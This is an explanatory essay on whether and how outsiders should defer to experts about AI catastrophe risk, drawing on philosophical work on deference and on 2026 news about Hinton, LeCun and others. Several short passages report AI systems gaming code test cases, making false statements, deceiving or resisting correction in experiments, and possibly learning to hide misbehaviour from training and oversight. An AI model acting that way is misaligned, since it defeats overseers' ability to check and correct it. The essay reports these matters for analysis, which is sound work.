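# When to defer to insiders in a field whose central problem is unsolved: the case of AI risk and alignment

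## What deference is, who the insiders are, and what is unsolved

Deference is adopting another person's opinion, wholly or in part, because it is theirs and not because one has checked the reasons for it. Most of what anyone believes about medicine, engineering or the distant past rests on deference. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, and nobody yet knows how to do this for systems much more capable than people. People who work on AI therefore have opinions about its dangers but cannot prove their expertise by pointing to a solved problem. People disagree about whether outsiders should adopt these opinions anyway. Some hold that informed opinion is still the best guide available. Others, including Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argue that no field of experts on the largest questions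 exists yet. A middle position is to defer only on some questions.

A US senator in the autumn of 2026 who wants to know whether AI could cause a catastrophe might ask Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the people who made the technology possible. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton addressed a briefing for senators at the Capitol on September 16 (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Two years earlier, he had said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), and in 2024 he had put the chance below 0.01%. The two men may not have meant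 exactly the same event, but different definitions cannot account for a more than five-thousandfold gap between their estimates. The senator cannot check either man's argument, and cannot use the prize to choose between them because both won it.

Real legislators were in this position that month. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress responded by calling for urgent action. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This lawmaker planned to defer to colleagues instead, favouring a select committee on AI because it could do the learning that would be a waste of the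 lawmaker's own staff time.

Choosing the expert whose answer one already likes is a bad method. The philosopher Michael Huemer recommends suspending judgment when experts disagree widely, because a question too hard for them is also too hard for a layperson. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the philosophical literature, calls this rationale powerful. But a senator who has to vote on bills, or a student who has to choose a subject, needs at least a rough probability to act on.

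### Deference and its neighbours

A senator who follows Hinton's argument step by step and finds it sound is not deferring, because she could go on believing its conclusion if Hinton changed his mind. In practice the distinction is blurry. *Epistemic deference*, a short online note, says deference ends when someone knows the "full story", meaning the reasoning behind their own position, and other people's reasoning well enough to state it as they would. By that standard, a student who can recite the case for catastrophe but doesn't know how LeCun would reply is still taking somebody's word that the reply fails.

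Treating testimony as evidence is also different from deferring, though it often leads to deference. A buyer who hears a salesman praise a car has received some evidence, but may be right not to change his mind. Deference begins when the listener's belief moves towards the speaker's because the speaker holds it. Philosophers disagree about how far it should move. Huemer and Linda Zagzebski defend what Worsnip calls the strong view, that a layperson facing identifiable experts should set aside her own judgment entirely, since she will probably weigh the evidence worse than they do and will overrate her own weighing. Jennifer Lackey objects that this would require people to believe experts who say something obviously absurd. Worsnip finds the strong view most plausible where experts nearly all agree, or where the layperson is incompetent to assess the evidence. AI risk meets only the second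 condition, since many laypeople can't competently assess the evidence but the experts disagree.

People also act on advice they do not believe. A junior engineer builds the version her manager prefers while thinking the other one is better, and a legislator votes with the party despite disagreeing. This is obedience or coordination, and it can be sensible, but it does not change what they believe. It becomes a problem when someone forgets that she was acting on a view without believing it. A new employee may adopt a laboratory's working assumptions to get on with the job, then a year later report them as her own conclusions.

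Epistemic modesty is the more general policy of moving one's beliefs most of the way to the weighted opinion of everyone at least as well placed to judge. A person can defer without being modest, for instance by picking one researcher and believing whatever that researcher believes.

A person's *independent impression* is what they would believe on the arguments and evidence alone, setting aside what others believe, and their *all-things-considered view* is what they believe after taking others' opinions into account. The encyclopedia entry *Independent impression* traces the first idea to a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, in which Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted word for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested the present name. Gregory Lewis later called the two "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

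In 2024 Hinton put the risk at more than 50%, but added that other people thought it was lower and that a number reflecting the opinions of everyone he knew would be 10 to 20%. The first figure is his independent impression and the second is his all-things-considered view. If the senator takes 10 to 20% as Hinton's own reading of the evidence and then averages it with LeCun's near-zero estimate, she counts the sceptics twice, because Hinton had already lowered his figure to account for them. Similarly, ten researchers who have each adjusted towards one another will report similar numbers, and a listener who mistakes these for ten separate judgments will be far too confident. A common norm among people who use these terms is therefore to report the independent impression in discussion and act on the all-things-considered view.

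The distinction isn't sharp. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that there are many degrees of indirection between verifying something and hearing it from someone. A safety researcher's "independent" impression rests on dozens of experiments that she has read about but never repeated.

### In what sense alignment is unsolved

Alignment can be unsolved even if the AI systems now in use mostly do what their users want. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. His colleague Jan Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable, after a period in which it was unclear whether alignment would hold up as the use of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at tasks) grew. Early results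 of that growth worried him, because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the test cases for its code and OpenAI's o3 made many false statements. Yet Leike also told Transformer, for *No, alignment isn't solved*, that the field is still working "on easy mode", because the models are not really superhuman. Hubinger agrees that the crucial difficulty is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and that nobody has yet seen how well present methods work for this.

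There is no agreed method for that harder case. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, an essay by a critic of current research, says that most technical safety work makes no progress on the hard part of the problem. It adds that many in the field share this complaint but don't agree on what the hard part is.

There is also no agreed test of success. People can judge a weaker system by looking at its work. When a system is more capable than its judges, good behaviour in a test could mean either that it has the intended aims or that it has become good at appearing to have them. In September 2026, Bengio raised a version of this worry about existing models. 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?") reports his warning that companies' efforts to reduce misalignment may only hide it, by rewarding and selecting the systems that cheat without getting caught. If he is right,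 the rate of detected misbehaviour could fall whether misalignment is decreasing or increasing.

Even the definition of the problem is unsettled. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* began as rough notes towards a definition. One of its conditions is being able to get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from superintelligent agents themselves. Someone who only wants to avoid disaster could drop that condition and call the problem solved much sooner. Two researchers who expect the same events can therefore give different odds of solving the problem.

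Medicine has open questions too. Nobody can cure Alzheimer's disease, and specialists disagree about what causes it. But doctors can set bones, treat diabetes with insulin and clear bacterial infections with antibiotics, and patients can see the results without medical training. Those successes give outsiders some reason to trust a neurologist's opinion on an open question. AI researchers have visible successes as well, since they have built capable systems that anyone can try. It is less clear whether success at building those systems is a reason to trust predictions about how systems more capable than people will behave. Nobody has yet demonstrated success at aligning systems of that kind.

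### Who counts as an insider

"Expert" can mean two things. The status conception, which Worsnip describes, counts anyone publicly treated as an authority as an expert, while the reliability conception requires a record of being right. Status is easy to see but proves little, since two winners of the same prize hold opposite opinions. Reliability would justify deference almost by definition, but a layperson can confirm it only by learning the right answers some other way, and then she has less need of the expert. Forecasts whose dates have passed partly solve this problem, because anyone can now check whether they were right.

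Four groups regularly appear as experts on AI risk, and they know different things. Machine learning researchers know how systems learn, what has worked and what tends to break. Many have never studied long-run risk in any depth, and LeCun and Hinton disagree about it despite their shared background. AI safety researchers have spent the most time on the arguments about risk, and they run the experiments in which models deceive, cheat or resist correction. They can claim to know how things might go wrong, but they can claim much less knowledge of how often they will. Most of them entered the field because they already thought the danger was serious.

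Staff of AI companies see things that nobody else does. Bengio said, again in 董's report, that scientists at the leading laboratories often notice risks months before a model's release. Staff also know what their colleagues think. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, accepted that Coxon could testify to common thinking at OpenAI and Anthropic after about three years there, but held that some of his other claims lay outside his expertise. An employee's testimony is good evidence mainly that many people at these companies are afraid, which is a different claim from saying that they are right to be.

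Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Strictly speaking, they are outsiders to AI. They can claim skill at turning scattered evidence into probabilities, which technical training does not teach, but they earned their records on questions that resolved within months or a few years.

The groups overlap. Hubinger is both a safety researcher and a company employee, and a survey of machine learning researchers will include some of each. None of the four groups has special authority on how much risk a given benefit justifies. Worsnip makes a similar point about epidemiologists, whose knowledge of how a virus spreads does not settle how to weigh infection against a child's lost schooling. A researcher who says "the risk is 10%, so development must stop" is offering both an estimate and a value judgment, and a senator may defer on the estimate but not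 on the value judgment.

### How far testimony should move a listener

Probability theory gives a rule for this. Express the listener's belief as odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the prior odds are those before the testimony, the posterior odds those after it, and the likelihood ratio is the probability that the expert would say this if the claim were true, divided by the probability that she would say it if the claim were false.

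Suppose the senator is initially 10% confident that advanced AI is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert tells her that it is. She thinks the expert would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises her odds to 3 to 9 and her confidence to 25%.

Suppose a different expert with the same credentials says the same words, but the senator knows she would say "dangerous" 95% of the time whether or not it were true. The ratio is then 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 and the belief at 10%. This expert may be honest and even correct, but hearing her opinion gives the senator no information about the facts because it doesn't vary with them.

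Usually the listener doesn't know which kind of expert she is hearing. Suppose she thinks the speaker is equally likely to be of the first kind or to be someone who would say "dangerous" regardless. The ratio is then 0.95 to 0.65, about 1.5, and her belief rises from 10% to 14%. Her suspicion that the speaker would say it regardless also rises, from 50% to 74%. The lawmaker who trusted people less because they made extreme predictions was therefore reasoning soundly, but incompletely, because the same calculation also calls for a small move towards the prediction.

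Much of the public dispute over AI warnings is about the denominator of the ratio. Hubinger supported Coxon in public, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), reported that many people saw this as a gaffe or as "fear marketing" ahead of a stock offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. The marketing charge implies that Anthropic's staff would talk this way even if there were no danger. LeCun's own remarks count against that charge, since he told Forlini that such talk is the worst marketing campaign imaginable. But he also thinks that people in AI safety usually "have an agenda to push", which would make the ratio low for a different reason. According to Solender, Coxon gave up his equity when he left, which makes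 a financial motive unlikely and sincerity likely. Sincerity isn't enough for a high ratio, however, because a sincere expert's ratio is still near 1 if the people around him would have convinced him of the danger whether or not it was real.

Under the same rule, a statement also counts for more when it is unexpected from that speaker. Suppose a habitual sceptic would say "dangerous" 10% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. Hearing him say it multiplies the odds by ten and raises the senator's estimate from 10% to 53%, while his usual reassurance lowers it only to about 9%. The composition of a panel matters for the same reason. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra as the experts for the September session. A senator could have predicted from the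 title and the guest list that she would hear warnings, so merely hearing them should have changed her estimate little. The arguments and incidents that the guests described could have changed it more, because she could weigh them for herself.

The senator can multiply several experts' likelihood ratios only if the experts judged independently. An expert who merely repeats another adds a factor of 1, which leaves her estimate unchanged. If she gives Hinton's warning a ratio of 3 and LeCun's reassurance a ratio of one third, the two cancel and she is back at her original 10%. But she chose equal and opposite ratios only because the two men are equally famous. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, as 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) ("'AI godfather' Hinton"). An expert that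 unsure of his number might well have given a similar one even if the danger were slight, so the ratio for the number itself should be closer to 1.

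## The case for deferring to informed opinion

Defenders of deference think that a senator who gets no guidance from Hinton and LeCun, because they disagree, would probably do worse by judging the arguments herself than by following the general run of informed opinion. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues for a strong form of modesty, in which a person should give her own conviction no more weight, on virtually every question, than that of any one of her equals.

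The argument for deferring has two premises. The first is that people who have studied a question for years are more likely to be right about it than a newcomer. The second is that the newcomer's belief that her own reasoning is good doesn't make her an exception, because the people who disagree with her believe the same about theirs. If both hold, she should give their view more weight than her own.

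### The informed are more often right

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, asks how an ordinary person should approach a public controversy if she only wants to hold true beliefs and avoid false ones. She could adopt the view of most experts, suspend judgment at once, or weigh the arguments herself. Huemer thinks weighing the arguments is usually a bad choice, though textbooks recommend it. Suppose she could use an instrument that is right 80% of the time or one that is right 60% of the time, but not both. She would use the more accurate one, and she should do the same when the less accurate one is her own judgment.

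When the experts agree, a layperson who thinks for herself might reach their conclusion, in which case she has gained nothing. If she reaches a different conclusion, the mistake is probably hers. In Huemer's example, if the two instruments err independently on yes-or-no questions, they will disagree 44% of the time, and the better one will be right in 73% of those disagreements. A layperson can therefore do better by overriding the expert only if she can tell in which disagreements the expert is wrong.

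Huemer also describes a student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studied moral philosophy thoroughly and concluded that moral claims are neither true nor false. The student's professor wouldn't adopt this conclusion on his word. But if the student's critical thinking isn't reliable enough for the professor to trust its result, it is hard to see why the student should trust it. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, replies that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, and that it also helps people to form a critical identity. That may be a good reason to teach it, but it doesn't make the student's conclusion more likely to be true.

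Huemer allows an exception for questions on which experts are too biased to have made a serious effort. Showing that they are biased isn't enough, though, because the layperson may be just as biased. Lewis puts the same challenge to anyone who dismisses a body of experts: "How are you better?" If economists forecast badly, they may have no advantage in forecasting over a critic who has never forecast anything, but they still know more economics than he does. If he does discredit them, the next best informed group becomes the one to defer to.

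The premise is easier to establish for doctors, who see how their patients fare, than for people who study superintelligence, which nobody has yet seen.

### Feeling sure does not settle it

Lewis imagines two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they know about one tree. Adam is 80% confident that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. An onlooker who knows only that they are equally good should say 60%, because leaning towards either of them would increase his expected error. Adam knows everything the onlooker knows about their abilities, so he should say 60% too. He shouldn't raise his estimate again because he finds the shape of the leaves decisive and thinks Beatrice doesn't see it. Beatrice also thinks that he is missing something, and his view of the leaves is already part of his 80%, so adding it after averaging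 would count it twice.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, supports the same conclusion with an example about horse races. Two friends judge a long series of close finishes, and each initially thinks the other equally good at it. Suppose one of them were entitled to be 70% confident that he was right whenever they disagreed. After enough disagreements, he could conclude that he was the better judge without finding out which horse won any of the races. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that neither friend is entitled to be more than 50% confident that he is right when they disagree.

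Some philosophers argue that a person who has read the evidence correctly may stand by her conclusion even when others disagree. Elga calls this the right-reasons view and attributes it to Thomas Kelly. It may be right about what the evidence supports, but it gives a senator little guidance, because people who have misread the evidence also think they have read it correctly.

Under Elga's own rule, which is subtler than splitting the difference, a person should be as confident that she is right as she would have been before thinking the question through, if told that this kind of disagreement would arise. Suppose two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first may keep her answer, because she would have expected in advance that an answer she found absurd would be wrong. That reason no longer holds if her friend finds $28 equally absurd and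 each of them has been wrong in about half of such disputes before.

The rule also requires less deference in politics than in arithmetic. Elga's Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she never regarded Beth as equally reliable on abortion. Disputes about AI risk also involve disagreements about related questions. A researcher who thinks language models are a dead end will discount the forecasts of one who thinks they will soon outthink people, and vice versa. A newcomer with no settled views on such questions can't discount either researcher on these grounds, so the argument for deference applies more strongly to her than to the experts.

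### How far to move

Lewis thinks a newcomer should move nearly all the way to the view of someone much better informed. He compares her brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. Once she has read the clock, she can learn practically nothing more about the time from the sundial.

Zagzebski (2014) holds in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. She considers this replacement, which she calls pre-emption, justified when someone conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. Zagzebski borrows the structure from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Raz argues that someone who buys and sells shares will do worse overall unless she lets the expert's advice replace her own reasoning.

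Arnon Keren objects that investors must either sell or keep a share, whereas believers can also suspend judgment, and might do better to do so in some cases where they disagree with the expert. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgment too, and that the follower should do so when the expert does. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), a later critique, finds pre-emption especially problematic when the expert and the follower already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. It seems odd to tell a student who has understood a proof to discard it because her teacher accepts the theorem.

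A companion thesis, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, is that an authority's belief gives the follower a reason to share it, whatever the belief is. Had the authority believed the opposite, the follower would have had reason to believe the opposite. Elga thinks such complete deference is rarely reasonable. He believes his weather forecaster when she predicts snow, but if she predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude she had gone mad.

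Pre-emption also provides no rule for cases where authorities disagree. The newcomer then has to combine their views, and "meeting in the middle" can mean several things. If Hinton's estimate is 50% and LeCun's is 0.01%, the ordinary average is about 25%. If she takes the geometric mean of the odds instead, multiplying 1 to 1 by 1 to 9,999 and taking the square root, she gets about 1 to 100, or 1%. Lewis admits that straight averaging isn't quite right, but hopes that a more precise rule will give effectively the same results. The results are close for Adam and Beatrice, at 62% by the geometric method and 60% by the ordinary average, but they differ 25-fold for Hinton and LeCun. The principle that equals deserve equal weight doesn't settle which method to use, because both treat the two men equally.

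### Deferring as letting someone else decide

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) count a person as deferring to an expert on a question if, for any decision that depends on that question, she would rather use the expert's probabilities than her own. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney. The expert supplies only the beliefs, and the person deferring still decides what counts as a good outcome.

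One of their examples can be put in terms of AI. Suppose the senator is 50% confident that advanced AI is dangerous. An adviser would be 90% confident of danger if it were real, and 80% confident of safety if it were not. The senator must bet on "dangerous" or "safe", winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. She expects to break even if she chooses herself, but to win 1 if the adviser chooses, because this adviser favors the correct answer in either case. In another of their examples, the adviser would be 80% confident of whichever answer is false, so letting that adviser choose would guarantee a loss.

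Suppose an adviser would be 90% confident of danger whether or not it was real. That confidence gives the senator no reason to change her own estimate of 50%. Suppose also that she is voting on a law that does 1 unit of good if the danger is real and 3 units of harm if it isn't. At 50%, she expects a net loss of 1 from passing the law, so she would vote against it. If she adopted the adviser's 90%, she would expect a net gain of 0.6 and vote for it. She therefore shouldn't defer to the adviser on this decision.

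Dorst and colleagues prove that this preference is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The premise that informed people are more reliable therefore has to be quite strong to justify full deference. A senator might use Hinton's probability when deciding whether to fund inexpensive safety research, but not when deciding whether to halt AI development. She would then defer to him on whether the risk is above 1%, say, but not on whether it is above 50%.

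Their account also allows deference to experts who doubt themselves. Under an older rule, a person should adopt the expert's probability, whatever it is. This leads to contradiction if the expert might be unsure that her own opinions deserve trust, because someone who learns both what she thinks and that she is the expert then knows something she doesn't. Under Dorst and colleagues' weaker rule, someone who learns that the expert's estimate is at least a certain number should have an estimate at least that high. So Hinton's doubts about his own figure don't rule out deferring to him.

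### When many experts agree

The case for deference seems to grow stronger as more experts agree. If many people estimate a quantity and their errors are independent, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number. As Lewis notes, the average of ten people's estimates is about three times as accurate as one person's, and the average of 100 is ten times as accurate. Elga accepts the uncomfortable consequence that someone who knows 99 equally reliable people, who have each judged a question independently, should let their opinions swamp her own, however carefully she has thought about it.

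But experts often don't judge independently. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from followers who would repeat his view whether it was true or false, however many there are. Goldman raises the same worry about large numbers of people who follow a small elite. Lewis complained that the effective altruism and rationalist communities, where much of the early concern about AI risk developed, preach independence but show "fawning obeisance to a small set of people".

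In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle is always true. For example, if followers chose their guru by comparing many candidates' past predictions, their allegiance is evidence that he is reliable, even if they now repeat him without thinking. In *Belief dependence*, Barnett (2019) proposes a different test: whether a listener should have expected the experts to agree. If she could have predicted with certainty that 20 experts would reach the same conclusion, their shared view is worth only as much as one expert's. By this test, agreement among AI safety researchers that the danger is serious counts for less than their number suggests, since many entered the field because they already thought so.

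Most experts are neither clones nor strangers to one another. They read the same papers and learn from the same teachers, so their errors are partly correlated. Statistics offers a simple way to allow for this. Suppose that *n* experts are equally accurate and that *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If each expert's error has variance *v*, the variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Independent experts would achieve the same accuracy if their number were

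*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If the errors of *n* experts have a pairwise correlation of *r*, their effective number of independent opinions is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). This equals *n* when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experts count as about 3.3 independent opinions. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is also about 3.3. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.05 would count as 6.9, so a senator would learn more from them than from the hundred.

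Adding independent judges can also make majority votes on yes-or-no questions more accurate. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of a panel of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody can directly measure how correlated experts' errors about an AI catastrophe are, because that would require knowing the true answers. Agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated, since experts may agree because they are all right.

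Correlation between experts' opinions weakens the argument from their numbers more than the argument from their superior knowledge. If each expert is far more reliable than the senator, their opinions deserve more weight than hers even if they are so correlated that they count as only one. But if each is only slightly more reliable, as may be the case on a problem nobody has solved, most of the reason to defer is that many of them agree, and correlation removes most of that reason.

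### How deference can produce a false consensus

Experts can make their opinions correlated by following Lewis's advice. In his example, Adam stays at 80% while Beatrice, who started at 40%, moves to 60% to take account of his opinion. Charlie judges the evidence for himself and also gets 40%. The average of the three independent judgments is 53%, but Charlie averages his own 40% with the 80% and 60% he hears from the others and ends up at 60%. Lewis points out that Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, because Beatrice's 60% already includes it.

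The distortion grows when another person then polls all three. They hear 80%, 60% and 60%, and calculate an average of 67%. Adam's opinion gets two-thirds of the weight in that average only because he refused to defer. When only some people in a community defer, the most stubborn members can end up with the most influence.

A reader's comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* reports unpublished simulations of the same problem. People guess a cow's weight one after another, and each guess is a weighted average of the person's own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more people defer to the crowd, the more slowly its average approaches the true weight. If they defer completely, everyone repeats the first guess. Someone who guesses late may well improve her own guess by deferring, but doing so makes the crowd's average less useful to everyone after her.

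Lewis's remedy is a norm that people report their independent impressions. If Beatrice and Charlie had each said "40% by my lights", anyone could have calculated the correct average. The norm also addresses the complaint that a community of modest people would never discover anything. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who pursues his own theories as a "worker ant" but thinks that as dictator he should carry out the consensus policy. Similarly, a safety researcher could spend years on an approach that most of her colleagues reject while accepting that they are probably right.

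Reporting impressions separately stops people from counting the same opinion several times, but it can't make the opinions independent. If Adam, Beatrice and Charlie all learned about trees from the same mistaken book, their separate impressions would share its mistakes.

### Who counts as informed?

Modesty is hard to apply to itself. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is a philosophical position, so its defenders have to decide how to respond to philosophers who reject it. Lewis concedes that most of the relevant experts probably reject views like his. He exempts modesty from its own rule, admits that this is inelegant, and notes that many other theories also have problems when applied to themselves.

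The more practical objection is that people have to decide whose opinion is informed before they can follow it. Lewis imagines asking in the early 1940s whether there would soon be explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than any then in use. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose the right group, an outsider had to see that the question was about physics. Lewis also observes that most philosophers of religion believe in God, although most philosophers don't, perhaps because believers are more likely to take up the subject.

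Both cases resemble AI risk, but they support opposite conclusions. If machine learning researchers are like the explosives experts and safety researchers are like the physicists, the senator should listen to the safety researchers. If safety researchers are more like philosophers of religion, she should discount their agreement. She can't decide which comparison is better without learning something about AI.

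The best reply is that someone who ignores the experts has also made a judgment about who is reliable. She has chosen herself, often on thinner evidence. Lewis accepts that modesty can't start from nothing. But people had to rely on their senses when they began to use scientific instruments, and they now trust many of those instruments over their senses. Similarly, a newcomer can use a little of her own judgment to pick some promising experts, then revise her choice as she learns from them. Judging people can be easier than judging their arguments, and Goldman lists several signs of expertise that a novice can look for.

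Lewis also suggests checking whether people in one group change their minds after talking to the other, or whether a third party with access to both has taken a side. The American and German governments, for example, both acted as if the physicists might be right about the bomb. One can also work out for oneself which considerations matter, and defer to experts on how much each one matters.

These methods become less useful as the newcomer has to make more judgments about selection, independence and relevance. Lewis admits that the exercise then starts to look like judging the original question directly. If no group shows any tendency towards the truth, he thinks modesty can lead only to despair, though he doubts that an individual would do better alone. He was then working on catastrophic biological risks, a subject so little studied that he had few peers to consult. For such cases he suggests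 imagining many equally reasonable people looking at the same evidence and asking whether they would agree. This can show someone that she is overconfident, but she still has no informed opinion to defer to.

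## The case that nobody has yet earned deference

Deferring to people who know a field makes sense only if they can predict what will happen in it better than a stranger can, and a person can read every paper in the field without gaining that ability. The philosopher Mizrahi argues that an expert's judgment counts as evidence only if experts are significantly more likely than novices to be right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, hold that expertise leads to superior performance that the expert can reproduce, though they note that some researchers identify experts by peer nomination instead. Nobody can show such performance at predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe, or at aligning systems more capable than people. Some people conclude that a senator should listen to Hinton and LeCun but need not believe them.

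### Where experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had built his career on exposing errors in expert judgment and Klein had studied fire commanders who judged well under pressure. But they agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. A stock trader also gets plenty of practice but lacks reliable cues, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted it.

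In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) had already argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. He found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Experts tended to do well where problems were predictable and repetitive and feedback was available, and worse where they had to predict human behaviour. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think most professions have it.

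AI research also seems to provide quick, repeated feedback. Someone who trains models changes the data or the method, and often learns within hours or days whether a small model predicts unseen text better. She can repeat such experiments hundreds of times. The largest training runs are rarer and more expensive, so she gets less practice at those, but after ten years her hunches about what will work probably deserve trust.

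People who forecast scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, get less practice. The feedback is clear, because a model either reaches a given score by a given date or doesn't, but it takes months or years to arrive. A forecaster may see only a few dozen results before the models, tests and training methods have all changed.

Researchers can't practise judging long-run catastrophe, because nobody has observed a system far more capable than people and nobody would survive to learn from a correct forecast of extinction. The nearest comparison in Kahneman and Klein is the long-term forecasting of political events, which they count as a "zero-validity" task because the outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, who forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. Trained AI systems may turn out to be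 more predictable than politics, but even if they are, researchers can't learn to recognise the regularities intuitively without seeing cases.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and his hunches came true. Alignment research could have a similar problem. If Bengio is right that training may select systems that cheat without getting caught, a researcher who trains against a bad behaviour will see it disappear and feel more skilled, even if the model has only learned to hide it.

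The senator also can't rely on how sure an expert sounds. People's confidence often reflects how consistent their information is rather than how good it is, so weak evidence that all points the same way can make them very sure. A detailed account of how AI takes over the world and an account of why it never will can both be perfectly coherent.

These findings are about intuition, but scientists can also use a well-tested theory to predict things they have never seen. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid destroying civilisation because they have recorded thousands of smaller impacts, know how impacts become rarer with size, and can estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use this example to show what forecasters of AI catastrophe lack. Some forecasters have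 estimated the computing power that human-level AI will need by assuming that it matches the human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and even a forecaster who got the arrival date right would not know from it whether people could keep control of the system.

### Judging the experts instead

A novice who can't judge the forecasts may still be able to judge the people who make them. Goldman's *Experts* lists five kinds of evidence she can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

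Goldman thinks that arguments help novices mainly indirectly. A novice usually can't check technical premises, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Debates about AI risk involve less jargon than most science, so a senator can follow much of them. But even the experts can't settle the most important premise, which is that training will give very capable systems aims that conflict with people's. A ready answer to every objection shows that an expert has thought about the debate for a long time, but it is weaker evidence that the expert is right when no experiment can yet refute the answers.

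Agreement can't guide an outsider while the experts disagree, and credentials do little better. Goldman treats a credential as a delayed form of agreement, since examiners certify students who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A credential is evidence of skill if someone earlier in the chain of teachers has demonstrated that skill, because that person's students have probably learned some of it. A doctorate in machine learning traces back to people who built systems that work. Nobody has yet aligned a system much more capable than people, so a credential in aligning such systems can't trace back to anyone who has done it.

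Interests are easier to check. In a study Goldman cites, 38% of non-profit-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A senator can find out who pays an AI expert and whether he owns shares. But company staff may gain by making their products look safe or powerful, and safety researchers may attract more funding if the danger looks serious. She may have to trust everyone a little less, which doesn't tell her whom to believe.

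Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. If an astronomer predicts a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, people there can check the prediction by looking up. Survivors of an AI catastrophe could also check a forecast of it, but by then it would be too late to choose an adviser. A forecast that AI will never cause a catastrophe can never be confirmed, because one could still happen later.

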